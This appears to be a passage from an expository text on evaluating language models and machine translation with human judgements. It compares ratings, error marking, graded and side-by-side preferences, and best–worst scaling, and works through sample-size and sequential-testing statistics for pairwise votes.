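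Scores also vary within a single study. When professional translators in the *Contrastive ESA* experiment rated the same translation twice, seeing one translation at a time, their two scores differed by about 10 points out of 100 on average. Scores from two different people differed by 20. All ten translation sources, including the human one, averaged between 5 and 11 points more when annotators saw two translations at once than when they saw one. The order of the systems changed little, but a publisher with a pass mark of 75 would have accepted four more of them using the side-by-side scores.

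Even a list of marked errors depends on how carefully the annotator looked. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had annotators review and edit earlier MQM annotations, sometimes their own. The quality of the annotations improved, mostly because annotators found errors that had been missed in the first pass.

The usual remedy is to standardise each annotator's scores to an average of 0 and the same spread, but this removes the absolute level. A standardised score of 0 means only that a translation was average among those the annotator saw, so it can't show whether the translation was good enough to publish. Standardising can also change the ranking. In WMT's 2020 Chinese-to-English results, as Freitag and colleagues list them, DeepMind's system came first on raw scores and sixth on standardised ones. The system that came first on standardised scores was fifth on raw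 ones, half a point behind DeepMind's.

A better remedy is to have everyone rate some of the same material. In 2025, WMT gave each annotator for a language the same control task, about an hour long, so that the organisers could estimate how strict each person was. The same idea works across years if annotators rate a sample of old answers along with the new ones. Direct rating therefore saves less work than the count of pairs suggests. Adding a 51st model takes only 100 new ratings if annotators still use the scale the same way, but checking that means rating some of the first 50 models' answers again.

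## The case for scoring two answers side by side

An annotator who has read two answers together usually knows more than which one is better, but a plain vote records only the winner, which is at most one bit of information. In a third approach, annotators also see both answers together but report more than the winner.

### Beyond picking a winner

The smallest change is to ask for a graded preference, where the annotator picks the better answer and says whether it is slightly better, better or much better. Without ties, that makes six possible verdicts, which can carry up to 2.6 bits of information. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe NVIDIA's rules for annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. "Slightly better" was for answers that were equally correct and followed instructions equally well. "Much better" applied when one answer was correct and the other wasn't. By these rules, the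 correct bread answer is much better than the friendly one.

A graded preference still doesn't show whether either answer is any good. Annotators can record this by scoring each answer while they see the other, as WMT's annotators now do, or by marking the errors in both.

Best–worst scaling, a survey method that Jordan Louviere developed around 1990, shows the annotator several items, usually four, and asks for the best and the worst. If the annotator picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. Only the order of B and C remains open, so one judgement settles five of the six pairs. According to *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), two sets per item are enough for reliable scores. For 100 items, that means 200 judgements, with each item appearing eight times. *You are an expert annotator* (2024), which applies the method with an AI annotator,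 gives the usual formula:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown.

The five results carry less information than five separate votes, because a careless choice of the best item can make three of them wrong at once. Choosing the best and worst of four items has only 12 possible outcomes, so it gives at most 3.6 bits, while five separate votes can give five.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used both methods to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. For the same total number of annotations, best–worst scaling gave significantly more reliable scores, and the advantage was clearest with about five annotations per term or fewer. The result may not carry over to evaluating language models, because annotators would have to keep four long answers in mind to compare them, rather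 than four words they can take in at a glance.

### Three tasks on the same translations

Song and colleagues tested side-by-side rating more directly in a translation experiment where the same three professionals judged each translation in three different tasks. It covered 377 passages from Chinese to English and 104 from English to German, with ten sets of translations for each language pair. The researchers arranged these sets in five pairs, matching systems that an automatic metric rated about equal because those are the hardest to tell apart.

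Annotators followed the MQM rules in both error-marking tasks, whether they saw one translation or two at a time. In the choosing task, they rated their preference on a five-point scale, from "much better" for one translation to "much better" for the other, with "about the same" in the middle.

| | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, errors marked in both | Two translations, better one chosen |
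|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Significant differences between systems | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Time per translation | 1 | about 1.2 | about 0.4 |

The Chinese-to-English results cover only 220 passages, because the researchers dropped those judged by one annotator who had marked far more errors than the others. The researchers measured agreement by calculating Krippendorff's alpha on annotators' judgments of which translation was better or whether the two tied. In the error-marking tasks, they derived these judgments from the penalties.

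Annotators agreed only fairly well in every task. Agreement rose by a large amount only when they marked errors side by side in German. Choosing the better translation without marking errors hardly improved agreement over judging one translation at a time, perhaps because, as Song and colleagues suggest, annotators had to weigh accuracy against style in their heads. Even the small gains may come partly from how MQM scores are calculated. One stray comma carries a 0.1-point penalty and breaks a tie, so two annotators who both think the translations equally good can be recorded as preferring different ones. That problem should be worst when there are few real errors to find. For the two systems that the metric ranked highest in German, agreement was 0.12 when annotators judged one translation at a time and 0.26 when they marked errors in both side by side.

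All three tasks found a significant difference in the same four of the ten pairs, and none did in one. The other five pairs divided the tasks:

- Only choosing separated the Chinese-to-English systems HW-TSC and ONLINE-A, and the top two German systems.
- Both side-by-side tasks, but not single marking, separated ONLINE-B from IOL-Research in Chinese to English.
- Both error-marking tasks put ONLINE-A ahead of ONLINE-Y in German. Choosing leaned slightly the other way, without a significant result.
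- Single marking and choosing both put a human's German translations ahead of GPT-4's, while side-by-side marking found almost no difference.

Song and colleagues conclude that choosing the better of two outputs is an efficient way to rank systems but can miss subtle differences because it produces so many ties. Annotators comparing ONLINE-A with ONLINE-Y called a tie 37% of the time. Yet choosing found more significant differences overall than either kind of error marking, in less than half the time. That count could easily have been different, since several results fell close to the 5% significance threshold and the passages came from only 16 Chinese and 30 English documents. Nobody knows which system in each pair was truly better, so a significant difference may also favor the worse system.

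### What a second translation changes

Seeing two translations side by side should help annotators mark errors consistently across both. If the translations share a faulty phrase and an annotator marks it in only one, their scores will differ because of a phrase that is the same in both. When annotators saw one Chinese-to-English translation at a time, they marked only 27% of shared errors in both translations. When they saw two together, they marked 68% in both. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%.

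About half of this gain also appeared between translations that annotators never saw together, where consistency rose from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. Song and colleagues think making comparisons sharpened the annotators' standards in general. But the annotators had marked the translations one at a time in 2023, for another project, and did both side-by-side tasks in 2024. By then they had another year's practice and had already seen the texts, which could explain part of the improvement.

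Annotators also marked different kinds of errors when they scored translations side by side. For Chinese to English, the total fell from 13,275 to 9,779, but major errors rose from 2,730 to 3,502. Style errors fell by more than half, while major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 to 3,027. Some of the change came from annotators relabelling style or terminology errors as accuracy errors. But when the researchers checked 50 passages from one system, they also found many accuracy errors that annotators had not marked in the single task. A mistranslation is easier to spot next to a translation with a different meaning. By the same logic, annotators may overlook an error that both translations contain. For English to German, the mix of errors hardly changed.

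In the one case the experiment could check, a system's score depended little on which translations were shown beside its own. GPT-4's German translations appeared twice, once beside those of an online translation service and once beside a human's. Their average side-by-side scores were −0.29 and −0.31, on a standardised scale where lower is better.

### What the strength of a preference adds

NVIDIA's study tested whether graded preferences and paired scores contain useful information that plain choices lack. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers, rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, and then marked their preference on a six-step scale. Wang and colleagues used these judgements to train reward models, which learn to score answers as people would and are used to train language models. If the strength of a preference were only noise, a reward model that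 learned from it should do no better than one that learned only which answer annotators preferred.

A reward model scores both answers, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference into a probability P that the preferred answer wins. Training on plain choices minimises −log P. The version that worked best with strength minimises

−m log P,

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A strong preference therefore counts three times as much as a slight one. Another version treated m as a minimum gap between the two scores. The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have one answer known to be better than the other.

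| What the reward model learned from | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Plain choices | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strength as a minimum gap | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then plain choices | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the judgements matters little as long as training uses all the information in them. Ratings and weighted choices did about equally well, and both beat plain choices. Adding weighted choices to ratings helped, but adding plain choices did not. These differences are small, though. With this many prompts, chance alone can easily move a score by half a point, and the researchers reported the saved version of each model that scored best on RewardBench itself. Raters also saw the answers side by side, so the study did not test ratings of answers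 seen alone.

Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had equal helpfulness scores, which the researchers offer as another sign that preferences add information to ratings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because annotators could not call a tie and the researchers kept only the three most similar preferences out of three to five. If five annotators chose at random which answer to call "slightly better", at least three would always agree. The same filtering, along with removing pairs with no clear winner, raised agreement from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.88.

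### When "much better" means different things

Finer preference scales help most if annotators use them consistently. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) found that reward models learned more from five levels of preference than from three, and more from three than from two. But the researchers generated those preferences from a computed score, and human annotators may use the levels less consistently.

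*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports on an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 graded comparisons. Annotators from the company Scale AI most often rated one answer "better" than the other, while ratings from the company Translated's annotators clustered around the middle of the scale. Translated's annotators judged the multilingual prompts, which may have been easier and so produced smaller differences between answers. The researchers also suspect that the two companies trained their annotators differently. If so, the meaning of "much better" depends on the annotator, much as the meaning of a 5 on a Likert scale does. Showing annotators both answers would then keep their personal scales from affecting which answer they prefer, but not how strongly they rate that preference.

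The same paper stopped using RewardBench because the best reward models scored above 95% and the formatting of some answers revealed which was right. The 2024 gains therefore need support from other tests. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some. Its reward model learns from the data how large a gap in scores separates "slightly better" from "better", rather than using a weight for each step fixed in advance. In one comparison on RewardBench, it made 282 errors, against 433 for a model trained on plain choices.

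Its advantage over other methods that use strength was less consistent. The best version came first in 7 of 12 combinations of starting model, dataset and benchmark. The benchmarks included the newer RM-Bench. On new pairs, it predicted the exact strength of the preference 30% of the time and came within one step 73% of the time. A program that always guessed a draw would have come within one step on about 55% of the pairs in NVIDIA's 2024 data.

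Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that votes for the better of two answers cannot reliably identify the best model, however many votes there are. Suppose model A answers a medical question better and model B answers a question about style better. Two developers agree on both verdicts, but one cares more about medicine and the other more about style. Their votes are identical, so any method that uses only votes will select the same model for both, and one developer gets the wrong model. Adding grades such as "much better" doesn't fully solve the problem, because the grades don't show how many slight wins equal one large win.

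Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected over 25,000 of these judgements. The annotators estimated that each judgement took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. In a small test, the researchers used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could say which model they preferred overall. A method that used the amounts picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a method that used only which answer won.

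The benefit was smaller when the researchers trained a full language model. Training with the amounts led to the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for training with plain choices. When they gave more weight to pairs with larger amounts, the gap grew to about four points. Nobody actually paid these amounts. The researchers also divided each annotator's amounts by that person's own spread, which keeps annotators who name large sums from dominating the results but assumes that all annotators see equally large differences between answers.

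## How many comparisons a significant result takes

A plain vote carries less information than a graded preference or an amount of money, but researchers can calculate in advance how many plain votes a study will require. The number depends mainly on how far the true win rate is from 50%.

### From a win rate to a number of votes

Suppose n people each vote once between models A and B, and there are no ties. If the models are equally good, A's share of the votes will be close to 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√n. For 400 votes, that is 2.5 percentage points. The result is significant at the 5% level if A's share is at least 1.96 standard errors away from 50%.

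Now suppose A's true win rate is 50% plus a margin δ. A's share of the votes then varies around the true win rate, with almost the same standard error. If δ equals exactly 1.96 standard errors, the study falls short of the threshold half the time, so its power is 50%. To raise the power to 80%, the true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors past the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 90% power, the extra distance is 1.28. The margin therefore has to be

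δ = (z for significance + z for power) × 0.5/√n,

and solving for n gives

n ≈ (z for significance + z for power)² / 4δ².

At 5% significance, this comes to 1.96/δ² for 80% power and 2.63/δ² for 90%. The 1.96 here is 2.80²/4, and it matches the 5% significance threshold only by coincidence. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends the same formula for planning human evaluations.

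| True win rate | Margin δ | Decisive votes for 80% power | Decisive votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,906 | 6,567 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 49 | 66 |

The formula is an approximation, but it works well even for the bottom row of the table. With 49 votes, an exact test requires 32 wins for significance, and a model with a true win rate of 70% gets that many about 81% of the time.

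Halving the margin over 50% quadruples the number of votes needed, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. Detecting a 60% win rate takes 196 votes, and detecting a 55% win rate takes 785.

Researchers with a fixed budget can use the formula to find the smallest margin they can detect. With n votes and 80% power, that margin is about 1.4/√n above 50%, so 100 votes are enough to detect a win rate of 64% and 1,000 votes are enough to detect one of about 54.4%. The Chatbot Arena lead that xAI called "commanding" is about that size, so a direct test between the two models would have needed roughly 1,000 decisive votes.

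The formula requires the margin between the two models, which is unknown before the study. Lee suggests estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, and the formula gives a sample size of 731 votes at 90% power. But the 95% interval around that pilot result runs from 42% to 70%. Only 66 votes are needed if the true win rate is 70%, while at 50% there is no difference to detect. A pilot this small can show that one model is far ahead, but it is too imprecise to set the sample size for a close contest. It is safer to choose the smallest lead that would change a decision, such as which model to release, and collect enough votes to detect it.

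### Ties, repeated prompts and many pairs

The numbers in the table count only decisive votes. If 40% of votes are ties, 785 decisive votes take about 1,310 votes in total. Counting each tie as half a win gives the same total, because it reduces the margin from 0.05 to 0.03 but also reduces the noise, since a half lies midway between a win and a loss. Lee calculates a steeper increase for half-votes, from 186 judgements to 300 in one example, but that calculation reduces the margin without reducing the noise.

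Ties are most common between closely matched models, where votes are already scarcest. The median tie rate was 11% across the Chatbot Arena pairs that Lee studied, but 21% among those with a margin of 0.10 or less.

The table also assumes that votes are independent. If several people vote on the same prompt, their votes tend to agree, because they are all reading the same two answers. With k votes per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of votes has to rise by a factor of

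1 + (k − 1)ρ.

With five votes per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the number of votes needed rises from 785 to about 1,410. This can still be worthwhile if prompts are expensive to write, since 1,410 votes at five per prompt use only about 280 prompts. But however many people vote on each prompt, a study with this correlation needs at least 157 prompts (785 × 0.2) to detect a 55% win rate with 80% power.

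The same factor applies when one person votes many times. If each annotator casts 20 votes and the correlation between an annotator's votes is only 0.05, the number of comparisons needed nearly doubles.

Lee tested for correlation between votes on the same prompt and found that it made almost no difference, but more than 99.9% of prompts had received only one vote for a given pair of models, so there was almost nothing to correlate. The test also didn't cover people who voted repeatedly. Lee's separate calculation is more worrying. If something about the website that month nudged all voters slightly towards the same model, giving any two votes a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes could detect a 55% win rate with 90% power.

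Comparing more models takes more tests, which raises the chance of a false finding. If ten models are equally good and each of their 45 pairs gets its own votes, testing every pair at the 5% level produces at least one false winner about 90% of the time. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the 5% among the tests, so each p-value must be below about 0.1%. The threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.26, and detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power then takes about 1,680 decisive votes per pair, or 75,600 for all 45.

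The number of votes needed per pair rises slowly after that. Fifty models have 27 times as many pairs as ten, but each pair needs only about 45% more votes. Together, ties and correlated votes add more. With 40% ties and five correlated votes per prompt, the 1,680 decisive votes needed for each of the 45 pairs become about 5,000 votes per pair.

### Stopping when the result looks clear

Checking the result as votes arrive and stopping as soon as it is significant makes a false finding more likely, because each check is another chance for a random difference to cross the threshold. If two models are equally good, checking at ten evenly spaced points raises the probability of a false finding from 5% to about 19%. That probability approaches 100% if the checking continues indefinitely.

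Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated the problem in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, using benchmark scores instead of human votes. Six equally accurate models answered 2,000 questions, and the researchers checked the ranking 200 times along the way. Two standard methods, both corrected for the number of pairs, ranked one model above another at some point in 30% and 51% of runs. With only one check, both did so in fewer than 4%.

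The simplest solution is to fix the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. With five evenly spaced checks, a p-value threshold of about 1.6% at each check keeps the overall rate of false findings at 5%. Detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power then takes up to about 965 votes instead of 785, but the study can end after the first 193 if the lead is large enough.

Other tests allow a check after every vote. Khosravi and Huo explain theirs in terms of a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes a tenth of her money on model A before each vote. She gains the amount she staked if A wins the vote and loses it if A loses. When the models are equally good, every bet is fair, so her expected wealth stays at $1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that she ever reaches $40 is then at most 1 in 40. The same limit applies to a second gambler who bets on B. The researcher can therefore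 watch both gamblers' totals and declare a model the winner as soon as its gambler reaches $40, with at most a 5% chance of a false finding.

If A's true win rate is 55%, the first gambler's money grows by about 0.5% per vote. About half of such studies would end within 600 votes, but a fifth would need more than 1,000. A sequential study must be able to run to just over 1,000 votes to match the 80% power of a fixed study of 785, so a researcher who guesses the margin correctly saves only a moderate number of votes on average by stopping early. The saving is much larger if the models are further apart than the researcher guessed. At a true win rate of 65%, the same gambler reaches $40 after about 150 votes on average, while a fixed study planned for 55% would still collect all 785.

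*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make benchmarks cheaper, also reports that the savings from early stopping depend on difficulty and that close models may need almost the full test. In Khosravi and Huo's data, finding out whether each of 395 models belonged in the top three on a multiple-choice exam took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most of the models were far from the top. For the 20 highest-scoring models alone, it took 31%. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) used a test that allows continuous checking on a group of benchmark results. It could not separate five of nine pairs of neighbouring models, compared with four for an ordinary test.

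*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a sequential test designed specifically for human votes. The test corrects for the number of pairs and uses a kind of tournament to direct new votes to the models that are hardest to tell apart. Unlike an ordinary test, it remains valid when earlier results decide which models to compare next.

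### How close real models are

Whether a few hundred votes are enough depends on the usual margin between models. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes each. Most were lopsided, with a median margin of 0.32, meaning the better model won 82% of the time. A few dozen votes would be enough to detect a margin that large. But six pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.072, which takes about 506 votes to detect with 90% power.

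Six close pairs out of 34 are too few to estimate precisely how common close contests are. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the share of close ones would run from roughly 7% to 35%. They are not independent, because the same models appear in several pairs. They were also not a random sample, because Lee could include only pairs with enough votes.

Lee found similar patterns in votes on images and computer code, but with much less data per comparison. In the code data, 27 of 66 pairs had a measured margin of 0.10 or less, and a pair needed only ten decisive votes to be included. With ten votes, a model whose true win rate is 70% has a measured win rate between 40% and 60% about a third of the time, so some of those 27 pairs were probably not close.

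*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used Chatbot Arena votes on three pairs of models from 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 won 52.3% of 493 votes against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 49.6% of 414 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 45.1% of 494 against Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. If none of these votes were ties, only the result against Qwen3-235B is significant. Detecting margins of these sizes with 80% power would take about 820 votes for Qwen3-235B, 3,700 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 123,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the difference is too small to be worth detecting.

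Lee argues that curated prompts make differences easier to detect, citing MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark with a fixed set of questions. In samples of 50 votes, the typical difference between two models was 6.6 standard errors on MT-Bench and 3.9 on Chatbot Arena. But the two sources covered different sets of model pairs, and Lee's other figures suggest the opposite. The median margin was smaller on MT-Bench (0.285), and three of its 15 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, a slightly higher share than on Chatbot Arena. The median margin of those three was 0.037, which takes about 1,880 votes to detect with 90% power.

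To explain this, Lee reports that preferences varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, for pairs of models that appeared on both. The comparison is flawed because nearly every Chatbot Arena prompt had only one vote, so its win rate could only be 0% or 100%. MT-Bench questions had several votes each, and averages of several votes vary less than single votes even if people's preferences are the same. We therefore can't tell from these data how much of the difference came from better prompts.

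### When the order settles before the scores

Someone ranking several systems may care more about their order than about whether each gap is significant. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a ranking of seven text-to-speech systems stabilizes as raters are added. More than 1,900 native speakers of ten Indian languages made over 120,000 comparisons between the systems. The researchers drew smaller groups of these raters and compared each group's ranking with the ranking from all raters.

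With all seven systems, around 100 raters were enough to produce nearly the same order as the full ranking (a rank correlation of at least 0.95). With five systems, it took about 200. The 0.95 threshold may explain why fewer systems needed more raters. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of seven still leaves a correlation of 0.96, but in a ranking of five it lowers the correlation to 0.90, so the five-system order had to match exactly to reach the threshold.

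Raters averaged about 63 comparisons each across the whole study, so 100 raters would supply about 6,300 comparisons. With 200 raters, the researchers also needed about 1,000 different sentences to get a stable order of five or seven systems, and about 500 for three.

The scores were still imprecise when the order settled. Their 95% intervals averaged about 21 points wide with 100 raters and seven systems, and 17 points with 200 raters and five systems. On Chatbot Arena's scale, 21 points is the difference between a 50% and a 53% win rate. The order could still settle because most of the systems were much further apart than that, with more than 300 points between first and last.

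The systems in second and third place were only about five points apart, and the researchers still counted them as tied after all 120,000 comparisons. If the points have their usual meaning, a gap that small corresponds to a win rate of 50.8%, and detecting it in a direct contest would take about 32,000 decisive votes. The order can therefore be stable even when some neighbouring systems are not significantly different.

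### Choosing prompts that separate the models

If many prompts produce ties, a researcher might need fewer votes by choosing prompts on which the models differ. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues tried this in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023), with models that are now obsolete. They had two models answer about 500 prompts and estimated how different each pair of answers was from the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. Annotators would then start with the prompts whose answers differed most.

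This worked best for two sizes of the same model. Compared with random order, the top 20% of prompts produced 54% fewer ties between two sizes of Flan-T5 and 22% fewer between two sizes of Dolly. When Flan-T5 was compared with Dolly, one way of measuring the difference reduced ties by 10%, and the other increased them slightly. Models from different families already tied less often, so there were fewer ties to remove.

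Reducing ties by these percentages may reduce the total number of votes needed by a smaller percentage. If 40% of votes would otherwise be ties, a 54% reduction in ties lowers the total needed for 785 decisive votes from about 1,310 to 960, and a 22% reduction lowers it to about 1,140. The saving would be larger if the chosen prompts also widened the margin among decisive votes, because the number of decisive votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of that margin.

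Choosing prompts where the answers differ most also changes what the result means. A model that wins 60% of the time on those prompts may win much less often on ordinary ones, where users would hardly notice which model they had. Boubdir and colleagues warn that their method can over-represent some kinds of challenge, and they recommend it for deciding what to judge first, not for discarding the rest. The method is more useful for learning which of two versions is better than for estimating how often users will notice the improvement.

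Lee considers a related method, which finds out during the study which types of prompt separate the models and moves votes to them. Every type first gets a small share of the votes, and the rest go to the types with the largest margins. Lee proves that if preferences are spread evenly across prompt types, no such method can do much better than giving each type its natural share of the votes. Lee also tested the method by replaying existing votes. On Chatbot Arena, it brought no improvement on average. On MT-Bench, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, barely above the 5% rate at which a test would find a difference between two equal models.

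Lee measures how detectable a difference is by squaring the margin on each prompt and adding up the squares, regardless of which model people prefer on each prompt. Lee proves that a difference can be detected if this total is large enough. This result is less useful than it appears, because the test in the proof requires knowing in advance which model people prefer on each prompt and by how much, which is what a real study is meant to find out.

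Suppose model A wins 70% of the time on half of the prompts and 30% on the other half, and the researcher can't tell the two halves apart. With one vote per prompt, the votes look like tosses of a fair coin, and no number of them will reveal the preferences on either half. Yet the sum of the squared margins is the same as if A won 70% of the time on every prompt, in which case only 49 votes would be needed to detect its advantage.

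The sample-size formula doesn't depend on this theorem, because the formula uses only the average win rate. If A wins 70% of the time on half of the prompts and 40% on the other half, a vote on a randomly chosen prompt goes to A 55% of the time, and the study needs 785 votes as before.

Moving votes between prompts rarely helps to measure an overall win rate, partly because votes are almost equally noisy on every type of prompt. Their standard deviation is 0.50 where the models are evenly matched and 0.46 where one wins 70% of the time, so no type should get many more votes than its natural share. Fixing each type's share, rather than leaving it to chance, does help a little. It would reduce the number of votes needed by about 9% in the example with 70% and 40%.

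### Using AI judgements to stretch a human sample

An AI judge can compare thousands of answers cheaply, but its preferences may differ from people's. Chen and colleagues examine methods that combine a small human sample with a large number of AI judgements. People judge a random sample of the prompts, and the AI judges all of them. One such method estimates the human win rate as

H + λ(R − C),

where H is model A's win rate in the human sample, C is its win rate according to the AI on the same prompts, and R is its win rate according to the AI on the remaining prompts. The weight λ depends on how well the AI predicts human votes.

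Suppose people prefer A on 52% of the prompts they judge, while the AI prefers A on 60% of those prompts and 57% of the rest. The prompts people judged therefore seem slightly favourable to A. With a weight of 0.4, the 3-point gap lowers the estimate from 52% to 50.8%. If the AI is equally biased towards A on all prompts, perhaps because it favours long answers, the bias raises both AI percentages by the same amount and cancels out.

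The saving depends on the correlation r between human and AI verdicts. With unlimited AI judgements and the best weight on them, the number of human votes needed falls by a fraction r². If people and the AI each prefer A about half the time, r is 2a − 1, where a is the share of prompts on which they agree.

| Agreement between the AI and human votes | Correlation r | Human votes to detect a 55% win rate (80% power) |
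|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 0 | 785 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 659 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 502 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 283 |

How well an AI predicts human votes can depend on which models it compares. In samples of 40 to 50 votes from Chen and colleagues' data, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with about 73% of human votes when the models were Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with only about 56% when they were Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. Agreement of 73% would reduce the number of human votes needed by about 21%, while agreement of 56% would reduce it by less than 2%.

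Chen and colleagues tested the methods on the three Claude Opus 4 pairs, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They repeated the test on 1,000 random samples, each containing 10% of the human votes. When they treated the AI judges' verdicts as human votes, the 90% interval missed the true win rate every time in three of the six combinations of judge and pair. The best correction methods produced intervals that contained the true win rate about as often as they should.

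Those corrected intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average. Chen and colleagues don't compare them with intervals from the human votes alone, but the usual formula gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26 for samples of 41 to 49 votes. The AI judgements therefore seem not to have reduced the number of human votes needed in this test. With such small samples and weak judges, estimating the correction may have added more uncertainty than the AI judgements removed.

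Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, also note that the gains from such methods are often small in practice. They suggest using the AI's predictions only for the kinds of prompt where it predicts human judgments well, because poor predictions elsewhere can cancel out the benefit. To avoid biasing the estimate, the same filter has to apply to prompts with and without human judgments.

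Better AI judges will save more human votes, but disagreement between people limits how many. Boubdir and colleagues found that their annotators agreed about 70% of the time. If two voters agree on 70% of prompts, there are no ties, and opinion splits in the same proportion on every prompt, then about 82% of people are in the majority on each prompt. An AI that always predicted the majority's choice would match 82% of individual votes. Its predictions would have a correlation of 0.63 with those votes and would reduce the number of human votes needed by 40%. Detecting a 55% win rate would still take about 470 human votes.

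## Which method gets more from the same human work

The human votes that an AI judge can't replace still take hours to collect, and a researcher could spend those hours collecting ratings instead. One argument holds that ratings are always the better use of that time. If an annotator gives one bread answer a 6 and the other a 5, the researcher can work out a vote from the scores but can't recover the scores from the vote. The data-processing inequality from information theory seems to support this argument. It states that processing data can't add information to it, so votes derived from ratings can't contain more information than the ratings did.

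### Votes made from scores

The inequality covers only votes calculated from ratings. Votes that people cast directly are new data, and they may be more accurate. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, using 100 workers for each task. They randomly assigned each worker either to give a number for every item or to say which item in each pair had the higher number. They then turned the numbers into votes and counted the errors in both sets of votes.

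| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, rating | Time, comparing | Time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
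| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks the error is the share of votes on which workers disagreed.

Direct votes had fewer errors in every task. The gap was widest for city distances, where votes inferred from workers' estimates were barely better than chance. Many people who can't estimate a distance in miles can still tell which of two trips is longer. The gap was only two points for taglines, the task most like judging a language model's answers. Each version of that task produced roughly 250 votes, so chance alone could easily explain the difference.

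Comparing items also took between 27% and 73% of the time needed to rate them. But workers made only one comparison for every two items, so a single comparison was not always quicker than a single rating. For taglines, a comparison took about 50 seconds, against 34 for a rating.

In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues later reanalysed six of the tasks. They found that the 2,017 direct votes probably did not come from the same distribution as 1,671 votes derived from ratings (p = 0.003). This suggests that people comparing two things don't silently score each one and choose the higher, which the argument for ratings assumes they do.

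Shah and colleagues also checked whether the advantage lasts when researchers pool several people's answers. They repeatedly drew five workers from each version and estimated the true values for three tasks. Comparisons ordered the items better in all three tasks. For distances, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.55 from comparisons and 0.09 from ratings. They also rescaled the values to a common range and measured the squared error. Comparisons had half the error of ratings for distances but slightly more for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). The workers who compared had made half as many judgements as those who rated.

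### The break-even point

If comparisons are less noisy than ratings but each gives less detail, the better method depends on which effect is larger. Shah and colleagues proved that the number of judgements hardly affects which method is better. When workers make n ratings of d items, the average squared error per item is dσ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a rating. Under Thurstone's model, the error from n comparisons is also proportional to d/n. Once a study is large enough for the theorem to apply, collecting ten times as many judgements therefore divides both errors by ten and doesn't change which method is more accurate.

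The theorem only places the error from comparisons between two limits, and the upper limit is at least 400,000 times the lower one. That range is too wide to show how much less noisy comparisons must be than ratings to be as accurate. For two answers of nearly equal quality, though, a short calculation gives the break-even point.

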